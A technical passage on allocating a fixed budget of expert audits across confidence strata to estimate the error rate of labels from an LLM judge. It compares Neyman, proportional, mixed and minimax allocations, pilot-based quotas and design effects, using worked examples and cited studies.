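Some methods set a minimum number of labels per stratum to prevent very small quotas. *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this when estimating the share of images that belong to a class, such as damaged buildings. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, stratified sampling guided by a model's scores had 31% to 39% less variance than simple random sampling when the model was a logistic regression, and 60% to 84% less when it was a stronger neural network. Part of the gain came from dividing the images into strata.

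A fixed minimum keeps the estimate unbiased when the scores imply that a stratum has no errors, but it doesn't prevent the failures above. The top bin of Post + reranking got five labels, more than the required two, and the high-confidence group in the example pool got 339. Both samples were too small for the size and variability of their strata.

A limit tied to stratum size gives better protection. The owner can average the score-based quota with the proportional one, so that every stratum gets at least half its proportional share. Compared with proportional allocation, this at most doubles each term of the variance, so the standard error is at most 41% larger, however wrong the scores are. In the example pool with the overconfident judge, averaging gives about 570, 271 and 159 audits and a standard error of 0.62 points, the same as a simple random audit. With accurate scores and a true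 error rate of 0.5% in the high-confidence group, the standard error is 0.35 points, and averaging keeps 85% of the variance reduction that Neyman allocation offers over proportional allocation.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation over score strata when a team has no relevant human labels. If the team has some, they suggest using them to simulate proportional and score-based quotas at the planned budget before choosing. Fogliato and colleagues also recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when the scores are well calibrated. Proportional allocation is a sensible default for an owner who has never audited a judge's high-confidence labels, because it already captures the gain from stratification and the possible loss from score-based quotas is unknown.

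## Learning the allocation from a pilot

An owner who doubts the judge's scores can use part of the audit budget for a pilot to find out where errors vary. An expert audits a small random sample from every stratum. The owner then estimates each stratum's standard deviation from the results and uses Neyman's formula to allocate the remaining audits.

Few people use a pilot to set the allocation. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, counted 991 trials with a pilot in a registry of economics experiments, and only 24 of them reported using it to decide how many participants each group should get. For accepted labels, the main difficulty is that a small pilot gives very little information about rare errors.

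### Pilots that find no errors

Choi and colleagues describe a pilot of ten labels per stratum. In the high-confidence group of the example pool, where 0.5% of labels are wrong, ten audits find no error 95% of the time. Even at an error rate of 3%, they find none 74% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and Neyman's formula allocates no further audits to the group, although it holds 80% of the labels. If the pilot finds one error, the estimate is 0.30, more than four times the true value of 0.07, so no result of ten audits gives an estimate close to the true value.

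Some rules ignore the pilot when this happens and return to proportional or equal quotas. When errors are rare, they would nearly always do so. In the example pool, more than 98% of pilots with ten audits per group find no errors in at least one group. Liu and colleagues had the same problem on HelpSteer3 with a pilot of 101 labels for 40 strata. With Qwen's scores, at least one stratum had an estimated standard deviation of zero in every one of 2,000 simulated pilots, so the learned quotas were never used.

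Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, analysed the problem for experiments with a treatment and a control group. They compared Neyman allocation based on a pilot with an equal split. At best, the pilot halves the variance of the estimated treatment effect, but there is no limit to how much it can raise it, because a misleading pilot can leave one group almost empty. (With strata, the possible gain can be larger, up to 69% in the question-answering data.)

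The pilot size needed depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution. For scores of 0 and 1 with error rate *p*, it is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3, which is about 3 at an error rate of 20% but 198 at 0.5%. Cai and Rafi examined a savings experiment in the Philippines, where the kurtosis of changes in account balances ranged from 67 to 310. In most comparisons, a pilot would have needed a quarter to a half as many people as the whole experiment to beat an equal split, even though the groups' standard deviations differed by a factor of two or three.

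Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) are more optimistic. In *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, they show that a two-stage design can beat equal sampling at modest sample sizes if the groups' variances differ and the pilot is informative enough. The high-confidence group easily meets the first condition, but ten audits are too few to meet the second.

### Adding half an error

Choi and colleagues avoid estimates of zero by adding half an error and half a correct label to each stratum's pilot results. If the expert finds *xₕ* errors in *mₕ* pilot audits, the stabilised error rate is

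(*xₕ* + ½)/(*mₕ* + 1).

With no errors in ten audits, the estimated error rate is 4.5%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21. That is three times the true value for the high-confidence group. The group therefore gets more audits than it should, but this is much safer than giving it none.

The most likely pilot result in the example pool is no errors in the high and middle groups and two in the low group. The stabilised standard deviations are then 0.21, 0.21 and 0.42. The final quotas, including the pilot audits, are about 749, 149 and 103. If all the audits contribute equally, the standard error is about 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.42 under proportional allocation and 0.33 under the ideal split. If the pilot instead finds one error in the high-confidence group, the quotas become 825, 103 and 72, and the standard error is 0.42, the same as under proportional allocation. If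 the pilot finds no errors, all three estimated standard deviations are equal and the quotas are proportional to group size.

A larger pilot spread in proportion to stratum size works better here. Suppose the owner spends 200 audits on it, with 160 in the high-confidence group, 30 in the middle and 10 in the low. The stabilised standard deviation of the high-confidence group is then 0.06 if the expert finds no errors there and 0.10 if the expert finds one. The true value is 0.07. The owner applies the estimated split to the whole budget of 1,000 audits and uses the second round to fill each stratum up to its quota, which gives a typical error of about 0.35 points. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) also sets its quotas from the whole budget, while Choi and colleagues split only the remaining audits. If the judge were overconfident and 3% of the high-confidence labels were wrong, the pilot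 would find about five errors there and lead to almost ideal quotas, with a standard error of 0.59 points, compared with 0.77 for quotas based on that judge's scores.

The added half error matches a standard Bayesian starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about the error rate. An owner whose past audits suggest a rate of about 1% could instead add one error and 99 correct labels. A pilot with no errors in ten labels would then imply a standard deviation of 0.09. *Bayesian Optimal Sample Design for Surveys with Heteroscedasticity* (2026) develops an allocation method of this kind and tests it with a pilot of 15 units per stratum, followed by a sample of at least four units per stratum.

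Yamin proposes a more cautious rule, which calculates a range of plausible standard deviations for each group and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. When the pilot is small, the ranges are wide and the quotas stay close to an equal split. In simulations based on four field experiments, with a pilot of 30, plain Neyman allocation sometimes left a group with no observations, which made the method's average loss infinite in six of nine settings. The cautious rule's average loss never exceeded that of the non-adaptive split by more than 0.09 percentage points. With a pilot of 500 in a stratified design, it captured 47% of the possible gain, compared with 31% for plain Neyman allocation. For this rule, Yamin suggests an equally split pilot of roughly *n*^(2/3) observations, or 100 when *n* is 1,000.

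### Why pooling can bias the estimate

After the second round, the natural way to estimate each stratum's error rate is to pool the two rounds and take the share of wrong labels among all its audits. This estimate is unbiased if the owner fixed both rounds' quotas in advance. It can be biased if the pilot's results determined the later quotas, because those results then also affect the pilot's weight in the average.

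An extreme case shows the direction of the bias. Suppose the true error rate in the high-confidence group is 0.5%. The owner audits ten labels from the group, stops if they are all correct, and audits 700 more if any is wrong. In 95% of cases, the pilot finds no errors and the estimated error rate is 0%. In the other 5%, the pilot's error rate is at least 10%, but pooling it with the later audits lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. The average estimate is therefore about 0.03%, far below the true rate, because the later audits dilute only the pilots that found errors. For rare errors, pooling tends to make the judge look more accurate than it is.

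The bias shrinks when the pilot is a small part of each stratum's final sample or when the quotas depend only weakly on the pilot's results. With the stabilised pilot of 200 audits in the example pool, pooling underestimates the error rate by about 0.05 percentage points on average. The typical error of 0.35 points already includes this bias.

### Two unbiased estimates

Choi and colleagues remove the bias by treating the pilot labels as known and using the second round to estimate only the rest of the stratum. Let *eₕ* be the share of wrong labels among the later audits, drawn at random from the *Nₕ* − *mₕ* labels outside the pilot. The estimated error rate of the stratum is

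(*xₕ* + (*Nₕ* − *mₕ*)*eₕ*)/*Nₕ*.

This is unbiased. Given the pilot, the later quota is fixed and the later audits are a simple random sample of the remainder, so the expected value of *eₕ* is the true error rate there. The expected value of the numerator is then the number of errors in the pilot plus the number in the remainder, which is the stratum's true total. Since this holds for every possible pilot, it also holds on average. Every stratum needs at least one later audit, whatever the pilot found.

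Suppose a pilot of ten high-confidence labels finds no errors, and 739 later audits find four. The estimated number of errors in the group is 0 + 79,990 × 4/739, or about 433. The estimate counts errors in the pilot labels without extrapolating them to the rest of the group, so the pilot hardly affects the result. Liu and colleagues call this estimate Completion.

The cost is that Completion largely wastes the pilot. If the second round is also proportional, the variance rises by a factor of

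(1 − *P*/*N*)/(1 − *P*/*n*),

where *P* is the size of the pilot, *n* the total number of audits and *N* the size of the pool. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the pilot was a fifth of the budget and the budget a quarter of the pool, so the factor was 0.95/0.8, or 1.19. In a pool as large as the example, it would be 1.25. Even with the ideal second-round split, a pilot of 200 would leave a standard error of 0.37 points instead of 0.33.

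To recover some of this loss, Liu and colleagues tested a fixed-weight combination, which they call Composite. It multiplies the pilot's error rate by a weight λ*ₕ* and the Completion estimate by 1 − λ*ₕ*. The weight is

λ*ₕ* = *mₕ*(*Nₕ* − *nₕ*)/(*nₕ*(*Nₕ* − *mₕ*)),

where *nₕ* is the number of audits the stratum would get under proportional allocation of the whole budget. In a large stratum this is close to *mₕ*/*nₕ*, so a pilot of 160 out of a planned 800 gets a weight of about 0.2. Both parts are unbiased and the owner sets the weight before the pilot, so the combination is unbiased too. If the final quotas turn out to be proportional, it equals the ordinary average of all the audits.

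A fixed weight works poorly when the quotas move far from the plan. Suppose a stratum of 100 items has a planned sample of 25, including five in the pilot, but the pilot results lead to only two later audits. Composite gives those two audits about 80% of the weight, while pooling gives them about 29%.

### Learned quotas on 19 question-answering systems

Liu and colleagues compared the three estimates on AttributedQA, using 250 human labels for each of the 19 systems. Fifty of these labels formed the pilot, five for each of ten score bins. The researchers estimated the standard deviation of the difference between human verdict and automatic score within each bin, then set the later quotas by its square root. Taking the square root dampens large differences between bins and is one of the remedies Cai and Rafi had tested. The next table compares the results with one-stage proportional sampling.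 A ratio below 1 means a lower mean squared error than proportional sampling gives.

| Estimate | Ratio with proportional quotas | Ratios with learned quotas | Systems where learned quotas lowered the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1.19 | 1.11 to 3.48 | 0 of 19 |
| Composite | 1.00 | 0.94 to 2.62 | 1 of 19 |
| Pooling | 1.00 | 0.52 to 1.97 | 14 of 19 |

Pooling did best even though its bias reached 1.83 percentage points for one system. The mean squared error includes this bias, but an owner who must report whether an error rate is above or below 2% could not accept that much bias. The usual confidence intervals also become unreliable after such a pilot.

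Quotas set from the automatic scores alone did better than the learned quotas, so the 14 improvements don't show that the pilot was worthwhile. For a fair comparison, the researchers kept the same proportional first round and set the later quotas from the automatic scores. With pooling, these score-only quotas beat proportional sampling on 17 systems and the learned quotas on all 19. They have no pooling bias because the human verdicts don't affect them. The proportional first round also limited the damage from overconfident scores. For Post + reranking, the system on which score-based quotas did worst, error rose by 25% instead of 72%.

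The learned quotas raised this system's error by 86%, even though a pilot should be most useful for such a system. The small number of pilot labels per bin may explain this. In the system's top bin, 77% of the answers have good evidence, so a pilot of five has about a 27% chance of containing only such answers. The differences between verdicts and scores would then be tiny, and the bin would get very few of the remaining labels, as with the zero-error pilot.

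Averaging the learned and score-only quotas worked better than using either rule alone. With pooling, the averaged quotas had a lower error than score-only quotas on 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7%. With these quotas, 99.4% of simulated evaluations picked the best system, slightly more than with one-stage proportional sampling. Averaging the learned quotas with proportional ones beat score-only quotas on only eight systems, but these included both systems with a reranking step, where the scores were most misleading.

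These gains did not carry over to the preference datasets. The average of learned and score-only quotas beat score-only quotas in one of eight comparisons, and the learned quotas alone, with pooling, never beat proportional sampling. The experiments estimated average human verdicts and used very small pilots in each stratum, so learned quotas could still help in a pool with three large strata and very different error rates. Still, the results suggest that an owner should not expect quotas learned from a few labels per stratum to beat a reasonable fixed rule.

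### When past audits replace the pilot

An owner who audits the same judge regularly rarely needs a separate pilot, because they can use the results of each audit to set the quotas for the next. Those results are fixed before the new sample is drawn, so they cannot bias the new estimate. The estimate can use every newly audited label, and the audit needs only one round.

A past audit of ordinary size provides enough information to set the quotas. Suppose the owner audited 1,000 labels from a similar pool under proportional allocation, 800 of them in the high-confidence group. There is a 96% chance that the expert found between one and eight errors in that group. If the estimated error rates for the other two groups are about right, any result in that range leads to quotas that give a standard error of 0.35 points or less, close to the ideal 0.33.

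The owner can also use past labels to check whether a pilot is worthwhile, by including learned quotas in the simulations that Liu and colleagues recommend for choosing between rules. The simulations must count pilot labels toward the budget, and the owner should tune and test each rule on separate labels. The old audits should match the new one as closely as possible in judge, instructions and budget.

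A separate pilot makes more sense after a change of judge, instructions or task type. It should be proportional and large enough to have a fair chance of finding errors in the biggest stratum. If 0.5% of that stratum's labels are wrong, it takes about 600 audits there to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, so a budget of 1,000 audits cannot reliably distinguish a stratum with very few errors from one with none before the main round. If the total budget allows only a few dozen pilot audits, the owner should use proportional quotas throughout and treat the whole audit as the pilot for the next one.

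## Oversampling high-confidence labels

Neyman allocation gives the high-confidence group of the example pool 533 of 1,000 audits, a third fewer than its proportional share. This may trouble an owner who worries most about confidently wrong labels. Choi and colleagues warn that auditing mostly low-confidence outputs can under-represent errors among confident ones. Weighting removes that bias from the estimate, but an owner might still want extra high-confidence audits to find more of these errors, to guard against a wrong guess about how many there are, or because they do more harm than other errors.

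### Three baselines

Oversampling means giving a stratum more audits than its proportional share. It can also mean giving a stratum more than some other rule would assign, so advice to oversample needs a stated baseline. Suppose the judge's scores imply an error rate of 0.1% in the high-confidence group when the true rate is 0.5%, but imply the correct rates for the other groups. The table compares the usual baselines with a design that puts 900 audits in the high-confidence group. Standard errors are in percentage points, and the last two columns give the average number of errors the expert finds.

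| Allocation | High | Middle | Low | Standard error, whole pool | Standard error, high group | Confidently wrong labels found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 339 | 393 | 268 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 71 |
| Neyman | 533 | 278 | 189 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 2.7 | 52 |
| Proportional | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Oversampled | 900 | 50 | 50 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 16.5 |

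Giving the high-confidence group 600 audits would exceed both the score-based quota and the Neyman share, but 600 is still a quarter fewer than the group would get in proportion to its size.

In the worst case that Liu and colleagues found for score-based quotas, the top bin's quota was 5 labels, while its proportional share was 25. The failures of quotas based on overconfident scores are a reason to audit more high-confidence labels than the scores suggest, but not more than the proportional share.

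### Finding more confidently wrong labels

Human review and ordinary data cleaning concentrate on the least confident items, so a random audit may be the only procedure that finds confidently wrong labels. The detection argument is that a larger audit finds more of them.

These premises are sound, but the yield is tiny. Compared with Neyman allocation, the 900 design spends 367 more audits on the high-confidence group and finds 1.8 more confidently wrong labels on average. It finds about 37 fewer errors in the other two groups. More than 395 of the 400 confidently wrong labels stay in the dataset under either design, so neither is a useful way to repair it. (A non-random search may find such errors more cheaply.)

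A better argument for oversampling is that it can help discover kinds of error. One example can reveal that the judge misreads a certain type of item, and the owner can then look for the rest. Suppose such a flaw affects 80 of the 80,000 high-confidence labels. The chance that the audit includes at least one of them is 41% with 533 audits, 55% with 800 and 59% with 900. Most of the improvement comes from reaching the proportional share of 800, and the same is true of the precision of the group's estimated error rate.

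Raising the high-confidence sample from 800 to 900 increases it by an eighth but halves the combined sample from the other two groups. An owner who cares about detection should therefore be reluctant to exceed the proportional share unless the other groups' error rates hardly matter.

### Insurance against a wrong guess

The owner has to choose an allocation without knowing the error rate of the high-confidence group. This group holds 80% of the labels, so misjudging its error rate can matter more than misjudging that of any other group. If the true rate is 3% instead of 0.5%, the pool has twice as many errors as expected and every design gives a less precise estimate. Extra audits in this group therefore seem a sensible precaution.

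Extra audits of the high-confidence group help guard against a wrong guess about its error rate, but only up to a point. If the error rate is 3%, which is the kind of case the extra audits were meant to cover, the best split gives the group 734 audits. The original 533 would be too few, but 900 would be too many. Giving the group 900 audits produces a standard error of 0.68 points, compared with 0.63 for the Neyman allocation based on the wrong guess and 0.61 for proportional allocation.

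The high-confidence error rate would have to exceed about 4.3% for the 900-audit design to beat the original Neyman allocation, and about 15% for it to beat proportional allocation. With the other error rates at 4% and 20%, no high-confidence error rate makes 900 audits the best choice for estimating the overall rate. Even at 50%, where the standard deviation is largest, the best split gives the group only 890. Going above the proportional share of 800 is justified only if more than about 6.5% of the group's labels are wrong, which would be a higher error rate than the middle group's.

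The 900 design also makes the estimate less precise if the owner underestimates the error rate in another group. If the high-confidence group is as accurate as expected but the middle group is 10% wrong instead of 4%, the standard error is 0.72 points, compared with 0.50 under proportional allocation. Setting the high-confidence group's minimum sample at its proportional share ensures that it is checked adequately without taking too much of the sample from the other groups.

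In *Screen Before You Add*, Mambelli, Rozza and Motta (2026) study when to add a new model to a group of models whose predictions are combined, and they sample the new model's predictions from strata to save computing. They prove that, without limits on how the sampled quantities may vary, every fixed allocation other than the proportional one is less precise than uniform sampling for some pattern of values. Oversampling therefore always relies on an assumption about where the variation lies, so it needs either evidence for that assumption or a different target.

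### When confident errors do more harm

The severity argument is that confidently wrong labels may do more damage than other errors, because they survive later cleaning or because users of the dataset give confident labels more weight. If the owner wants to estimate total harm, the audit needs to weight errors by severity instead of counting them equally.

Let *gₕ* be the harm done by one wrong label in stratum *h*, with ordinary errors set to 1. The average harm per label is

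*G* = Σ *Wₕgₕpₕ*,

and the owner estimates it by putting the error rates found in the audit in place of *pₕ*. Each stratum's variance is multiplied by *gₕ*², so the best allocation becomes

*nₕ* = *nWₕgₕSₕ*/Σ *WₖgₖSₖ*,

where the sum runs over all strata *k*. Harm affects the quotas more strongly than frequency does. Making errors in a stratum five times as harmful multiplies its audit rate relative to the others by five, while making rare errors five times as common multiplies it by only about 2.2, the square root of five.

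If a confidently wrong label does five times the harm of any other wrong label, the best split of 1,000 audits gives about 851 to the high-confidence group and about 89 and 60 to the other two. This is more than the high-confidence group's proportional share of 800. Such oversampling is optimal only when the harm factor exceeds about 3.5. For factors between 1 and about 3.5, the group should get more than its Neyman share of 533 but less than its proportional share. An allocation of 900 would be optimal only at a factor of about eight.

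Even when a high-confidence error counts five times as much as any other, the best split is only slightly more precise than proportional allocation. The pool's total harm is 5 × 400 + 600 + 1,000 = 3,600 units, or 3.6 per 100 labels. The standard error of that figure is 1.05 with the best split, 1.06 with proportional allocation, 1.07 with the 900 design and 1.24 with the Neyman allocation for the plain error rate. An owner who cares about harm should therefore sample more than the 533 high-confidence labels in that Neyman allocation, but could stop at the proportional 800 and lose almost no precision.

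The factor of five is a judgement that can't be checked from the audit, so the owner should also report the plain error rate. With 851, 89 and 60 audits, the plain error rate has a standard error of 0.45 points, about the same as for a simple random audit.

The harm from a wrong label may depend more on the task than on the label's confidence. An error on a medical question may be dangerous at any confidence, while even a high-confidence error on a trivial item may do no damage. If so, the owner should stratify by task type and assign higher severity to the dangerous tasks, because oversampling all high-confidence labels would use most of the extra audits on labels that would do no harm if wrong.

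Harm is also harder to estimate when it varies within a stratum. Suppose one in ten confidently wrong labels does 50 times the ordinary harm and the other nine do none. The average harm is still five units, but the 2,000 units now come from 40 labels among 80,000. If nobody can recognise these labels in advance, the best split gives the high-confidence group 948 of the 1,000 audits, and there is still a 62% chance that they include none of the 40. The standard error is 3.0 units per 100 labels, almost as large as the 3.6 being estimated. No allocation of 1,000 audits can measure such harm well, so the owner would need either a feature that separates the dangerous items or many more audits.

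### The price of 900 audits

For the plain error rate, the 900 design has a standard error of 0.54 points, compared with 0.33 under Neyman allocation. The 900 design has 1.47 times the variance of a simple random audit, so its 1,000 audits are about as precise as 680 simple random ones. The owner would need about 2,570 audits in the 900 design's proportions to match the precision of 1,000 under Neyman allocation.

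The loss of precision comes from the middle and low groups, which now receive fewer audits. They hold a fifth of the labels but account for 88% of the variance. The middle group alone contributes 60%, because each error found there now has a weight of 300 and adds 0.3 percentage points to the estimate. Even the best split of the remaining 100 audits between these groups, about 60 and 40, lowers the standard error only to 0.53.

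### Kish's design effect

The ratio of 1.47 is a design effect, a term the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. A design effect is the variance of an estimate under a given design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the effective sample size, here 680.

Calculating the true ratio requires the error rates. Kish also proposed a shortcut that needs only the weights. If *wᵢ* is the weight of audited label *i*, the shortcut is

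*n* Σ *wᵢ*²/(Σ *wᵢ*)², which for a stratified audit equals *n* Σ *Wₕ*²/*nₕ*.

The result is 1 when all weights are equal and rises as they become more unequal. Survey designers use it widely because they can calculate it before collecting any data. For audits of accepted labels, however, it can be badly wrong:

| Allocation | Kish's design effect | True ratio to a simple random audit |
|---|---|---|
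| Neyman | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| Equal | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| Proportional | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 900, 50 and 50 | 1.21 | 1.47 |

Kish's measure ranks the 900 design ahead of Neyman allocation, although the 900 design's true variance is 2.6 times as large. The 900 design is worth 826 simple random audits under Kish's measure and the Neyman design is worth 772, but the correct figures are 680 and 1,750.

Kalton, Brick and Lê explain in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that the shortcut assumes every stratum has the same mean and variance. Unequal weights then bring no benefit, so all variation in the weights counts as a loss and the shortcut can never fall below 1. Apart from the factor *n*, it is the same sum that appears in Hoeffding's inequality, which also favours proportional allocation.

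Their examples use two regions with 80% and 20% of a population and samples of equal size, for which Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.36. If 50% of people in the larger region and 80% in the smaller have some characteristic, the true design effect is 1.35. With those shares swapped, it is 1.16. They consider Kish's formula adequate for most planning in this range, where the variances in the two regions differ little. With shares of 5% in the larger region and 50% in the smaller, the true design effect is 0.67. Accepted labels resemble this last case because their error rates are near zero.

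In the example pool, the shortcut overstates the variance of the Neyman design, which uses unequal weights to put more audits where errors vary most. It understates the variance of the 900 design, which uses unequal weights to put fewer there. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* notes that Kish derived the measure for weights that vary for reasons other than efficiency, and that he pointed out in 1992 that it can be wrong in other cases. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter (2020) give the same warning in *Kish design effect*, the documentation for a software function that calculates the measure.

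An owner who has rough estimates of the error rates should instead divide the stratified variance, Σ *Wₕ*²*Sₕ*²/*nₕ*, by *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Even guessed rates are probably closer to the truth than the assumption that all strata are alike.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum number of audits for a stratum, which the owner sets before dividing the rest by Neyman's rule.

With a floor at its proportional share, the high-confidence group gets 800 audits and the other two get about 119 and 81. The standard error is 0.40 points if the high-confidence error rate is 0.5% and 0.60 if it is 3%. Both are slightly lower than the 0.42 and 0.61 under proportional allocation, because Neyman's rule improves the split between the smaller groups. The floor also guarantees that the high-confidence labels, however bad they are, add no more to the variance than they would under proportional allocation.

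A lower floor loses less precision when the high-confidence error rate is low. With a floor at three quarters of the proportional share, the stratum contributes at most a third more to the variance than under proportional allocation. In the example pool, this gives 600, 238 and 162 audits. The standard error is 0.34 points at a high-confidence error rate of 0.5%, barely above the optimum, and 0.61 points at 3%, the same as under proportional allocation. The full proportional floor is worthwhile if the owner thinks the error rate could be much higher than 3%, or wants a precise estimate for the group itself.

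Floors protect only the strata that have them, so small groups that could contain surprises need their own.

### Mixing two allocations

Averaging two allocations protects every stratum. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa (2018) report that INSEE, the French statistics office, often averages the proportional and Neyman allocations in its business surveys. For the example pool, the average allocation is 667, 214 and 119. Its standard error is 0.35 points if the high-confidence error rate is 0.5%, as assumed, and 0.59 if the rate is really 3%. To two decimal places, the best possible split at 3% also has a standard error of 0.59, even though the owner calculated the average allocation using the incorrect 0.5% rate.

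The mixing share can differ from one half. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* chooses it by weighing the inequality of the weights against the distance from Neyman allocation. The paper proves that there is a flat region near the optimum, and its simulations of a business survey show that one half is not always the most effective choice. The share also has little effect in the example pool. When proportional allocation makes up between a quarter and three quarters of the mixture, the standard error stays between 0.34 and 0.37 points at 0.5%, and between 0.59 and 0.61 at 3%.

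Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixing share from data. Their method selects individual items, with probabilities between those of uniform sampling and sampling guided by a model's uncertainty. It estimates the size of the model's errors on different items and picks the share with the lowest estimated variance. In large samples, the result is no worse than uniform or uncertainty-guided sampling alone, provided that the error estimates become accurate. Poor estimates would undermine this guarantee, so as a safeguard they choose the share with the lowest worst-case variance when the true errors can differ from the estimates by up to a set amount. The larger that amount, the closer the sampling can move to uniform.

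One example of the method uses a survey on approval of a presidential candidate and a model trained on little data. Sampling guided by the model's uncertainty was less precise than uniform sampling because it gave some people very small chances of selection. The robust mixture was more precise than either. The same reasoning applies to quotas by stratum, where an owner can use past audits to compare several mixing shares before choosing one.

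### Planning for the worst plausible error rates

Some owners can give a range for each error rate but not a single value. A minimax allocation minimizes the largest variance possible within those ranges. For error rates below 50%, a higher rate means a higher variance. If each stratum's rate can vary independently within its range, the variance is largest when every rate is at the top of its range, whatever the allocation. The minimax allocation then follows from applying Neyman's rule to those top rates.

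If the high-confidence error rate lies between 0.5% and 3% and the other rates are known, this gives the three strata 734, 158 and 108 audits. The standard error is at most 0.59 percentage points, or 0.37 if the true rate is 0.5%. The high-confidence stratum still gets less than its proportional share. If the owner has to allow for a 50% error rate in every stratum, the allocation is proportional again.

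Mambelli and colleagues use the same idea when they set quotas from the range of possible values in each stratum. They then average this minimax allocation with the proportional allocation. For strata of equal size, they prove that the averaged allocation has a bound on estimation error no larger than that of the proportional allocation and at most √2 times that of the minimax allocation alone.

Minimax planning optimises for the worst case, so it can waste audits if the error rate turns out to be low. An alternative is to compare each design's variance with the lowest achievable at each plausible error rate, and choose the design whose largest relative excess is smallest. For a high-confidence error rate between 0.5% and 3%, this gives about 633, 218 and 149 audits. The variance is then less than 5% above its minimum at both ends of the range, and no further above it in between, because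 the excess grows with the distance from the ideal allocation.

Researchers have applied worst-case planning to other kinds of uncertainty. *Cost Issue in Estimation of Proportion in a Finite Population* (2019) considers two strata and a limited budget. In its numerical example, the proposed allocation, which needs no pilot sample, has a worst-case variance up to 30% lower than simple random sampling. *On the Semidefinite Representability of Continuous Quadratic Submodular Minimization* (2025) assumes only limited information about the joint distribution of the probabilities in three strata. It compares the worst-case performance of every way to divide 30 observations among the strata.

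The mix of labels may be uncertain too, because an owner might audit a pool now and later use the results for datasets with different shares of easy and difficult items. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares designs for three possible mixes of four strata, with a budget of 400 observations. Designs optimised for a single mix had worst-case widths (a measure of imprecision) of 0.079 to 0.090 across the three mixes. The minimax design, which minimises the worst-case width, reduced this to 0.073. It allocated between 10% and 41% of the observations to each stratum.

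### A precision target for the high-confidence group

Sometimes the owner needs the high-confidence error rate itself, for example to decide whether those labels are good enough for training a model. Kalton and colleagues describe the same conflict in national surveys that must also produce regional figures, where a compromise allocation may work reasonably well for both purposes.

The direct solution is to state a target for the group. A standard error of 0.25 points at an error rate of 0.5% requires

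0.005 × 0.995/0.0025² ≈ 796 audits.

Within a budget of 1,000, this leaves 204 audits for the other groups and gives an overall standard error of about 0.40 points. But the budget may be flexible. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* sets limits on the relative error for individual strata and for the whole population, then finds the smallest total sample that meets them all. If the owner wants a standard error of 0.25 points for the high-confidence group and the same overall precision as 1,000 audits under Neyman allocation, the groups need about 796, 202 and 137 audits, or 1,135 in total. Adding 135 audits to meet both targets is much better than taking hundreds from the smaller groups.

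Relative targets can be unreasonably strict for rare errors. A standard error of 0.25 points is half of a 0.5% error rate, and reducing it to a fifth of that rate would take nearly 5,000 audits in this group alone. A target in percentage points is usually easier to justify, because the owner can tie it to a decision. If the rate turns out to be 3%, the 796 audits will give a standard error of 0.60 points instead of 0.25, which is still precise enough to show that the rate is far above 0.5%.

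Survey statisticians also use power allocation, which in its simplest form gives each stratum audits in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0 and 1. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, found that a simple version can do almost as well as the optimum when both stratum and overall precision matter. However, power allocation shifts audits from large strata to small ones, so it is suited to protecting rare task types and would give a dominant high-confidence group less than its proportional share.

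### Matching the allocation to the aim

The following table compares the allocations for the overall error rate, in percentage points:

| Allocation | High | Middle | Low | Standard error if high group is 0.5% wrong | Standard error if high group is 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, assuming 0.5% | 533 | 278 | 189 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Smallest relative excess | 633 | 218 | 149 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
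| Average of Neyman and proportional | 667 | 214 | 119 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Minimax, up to 3% | 734 | 158 | 108 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Proportional floor for high group | 800 | 119 | 81 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Proportional | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Oversampled | 900 | 50 | 50 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

An owner who mainly wants the overall error rate and has a rough guess at the rate in each group should average the Neyman and proportional allocations. This is simple and loses little precision when the guess is right. An owner who can justify a range for each rate could use one of the worst-case rules instead, although the results here are nearly the same. Proportional allocation is the natural choice when there is no reliable information about any group.

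A floor at the proportional share suits an owner who needs the overall error rate but also wants to notice new kinds of confident error or an increase in confident errors. If a decision depends on the high-confidence error rate alone, a precision target is better than a floor, because the owner can use it to calculate how many audits the decision requires and check whether the budget covers them.

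Giving high-confidence labels more than their proportional share of audits makes sense when the owner is estimating harm and can argue that confidently wrong labels are several times as harmful as other wrong labels, or when a precision target for the high-confidence group requires it. The owner should set the severity factor or the target before the audit and still audit enough labels in the other groups to estimate their error rates.

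## Searching for and repairing confident errors

The audits described so far estimate how many accepted labels are wrong. An owner may also want the same experts to find confidently wrong labels, which help explain the judge's mistakes, or to correct enough labels to make the dataset usable. Each goal calls for checking different labels. In the example pool, 1,000 checks under Neyman allocation estimate the error rate with a standard error of 0.33 percentage points and find about 52 errors. Checking 1,000 low-confidence labels instead corrects about 200 errors but provides no information about the other 95,000 labels. A search for confident errors is poorly suited to both estimating the error rate and correcting the dataset, because it targets labels that seem likely to be wrong.

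### Paying people to beat the classifier

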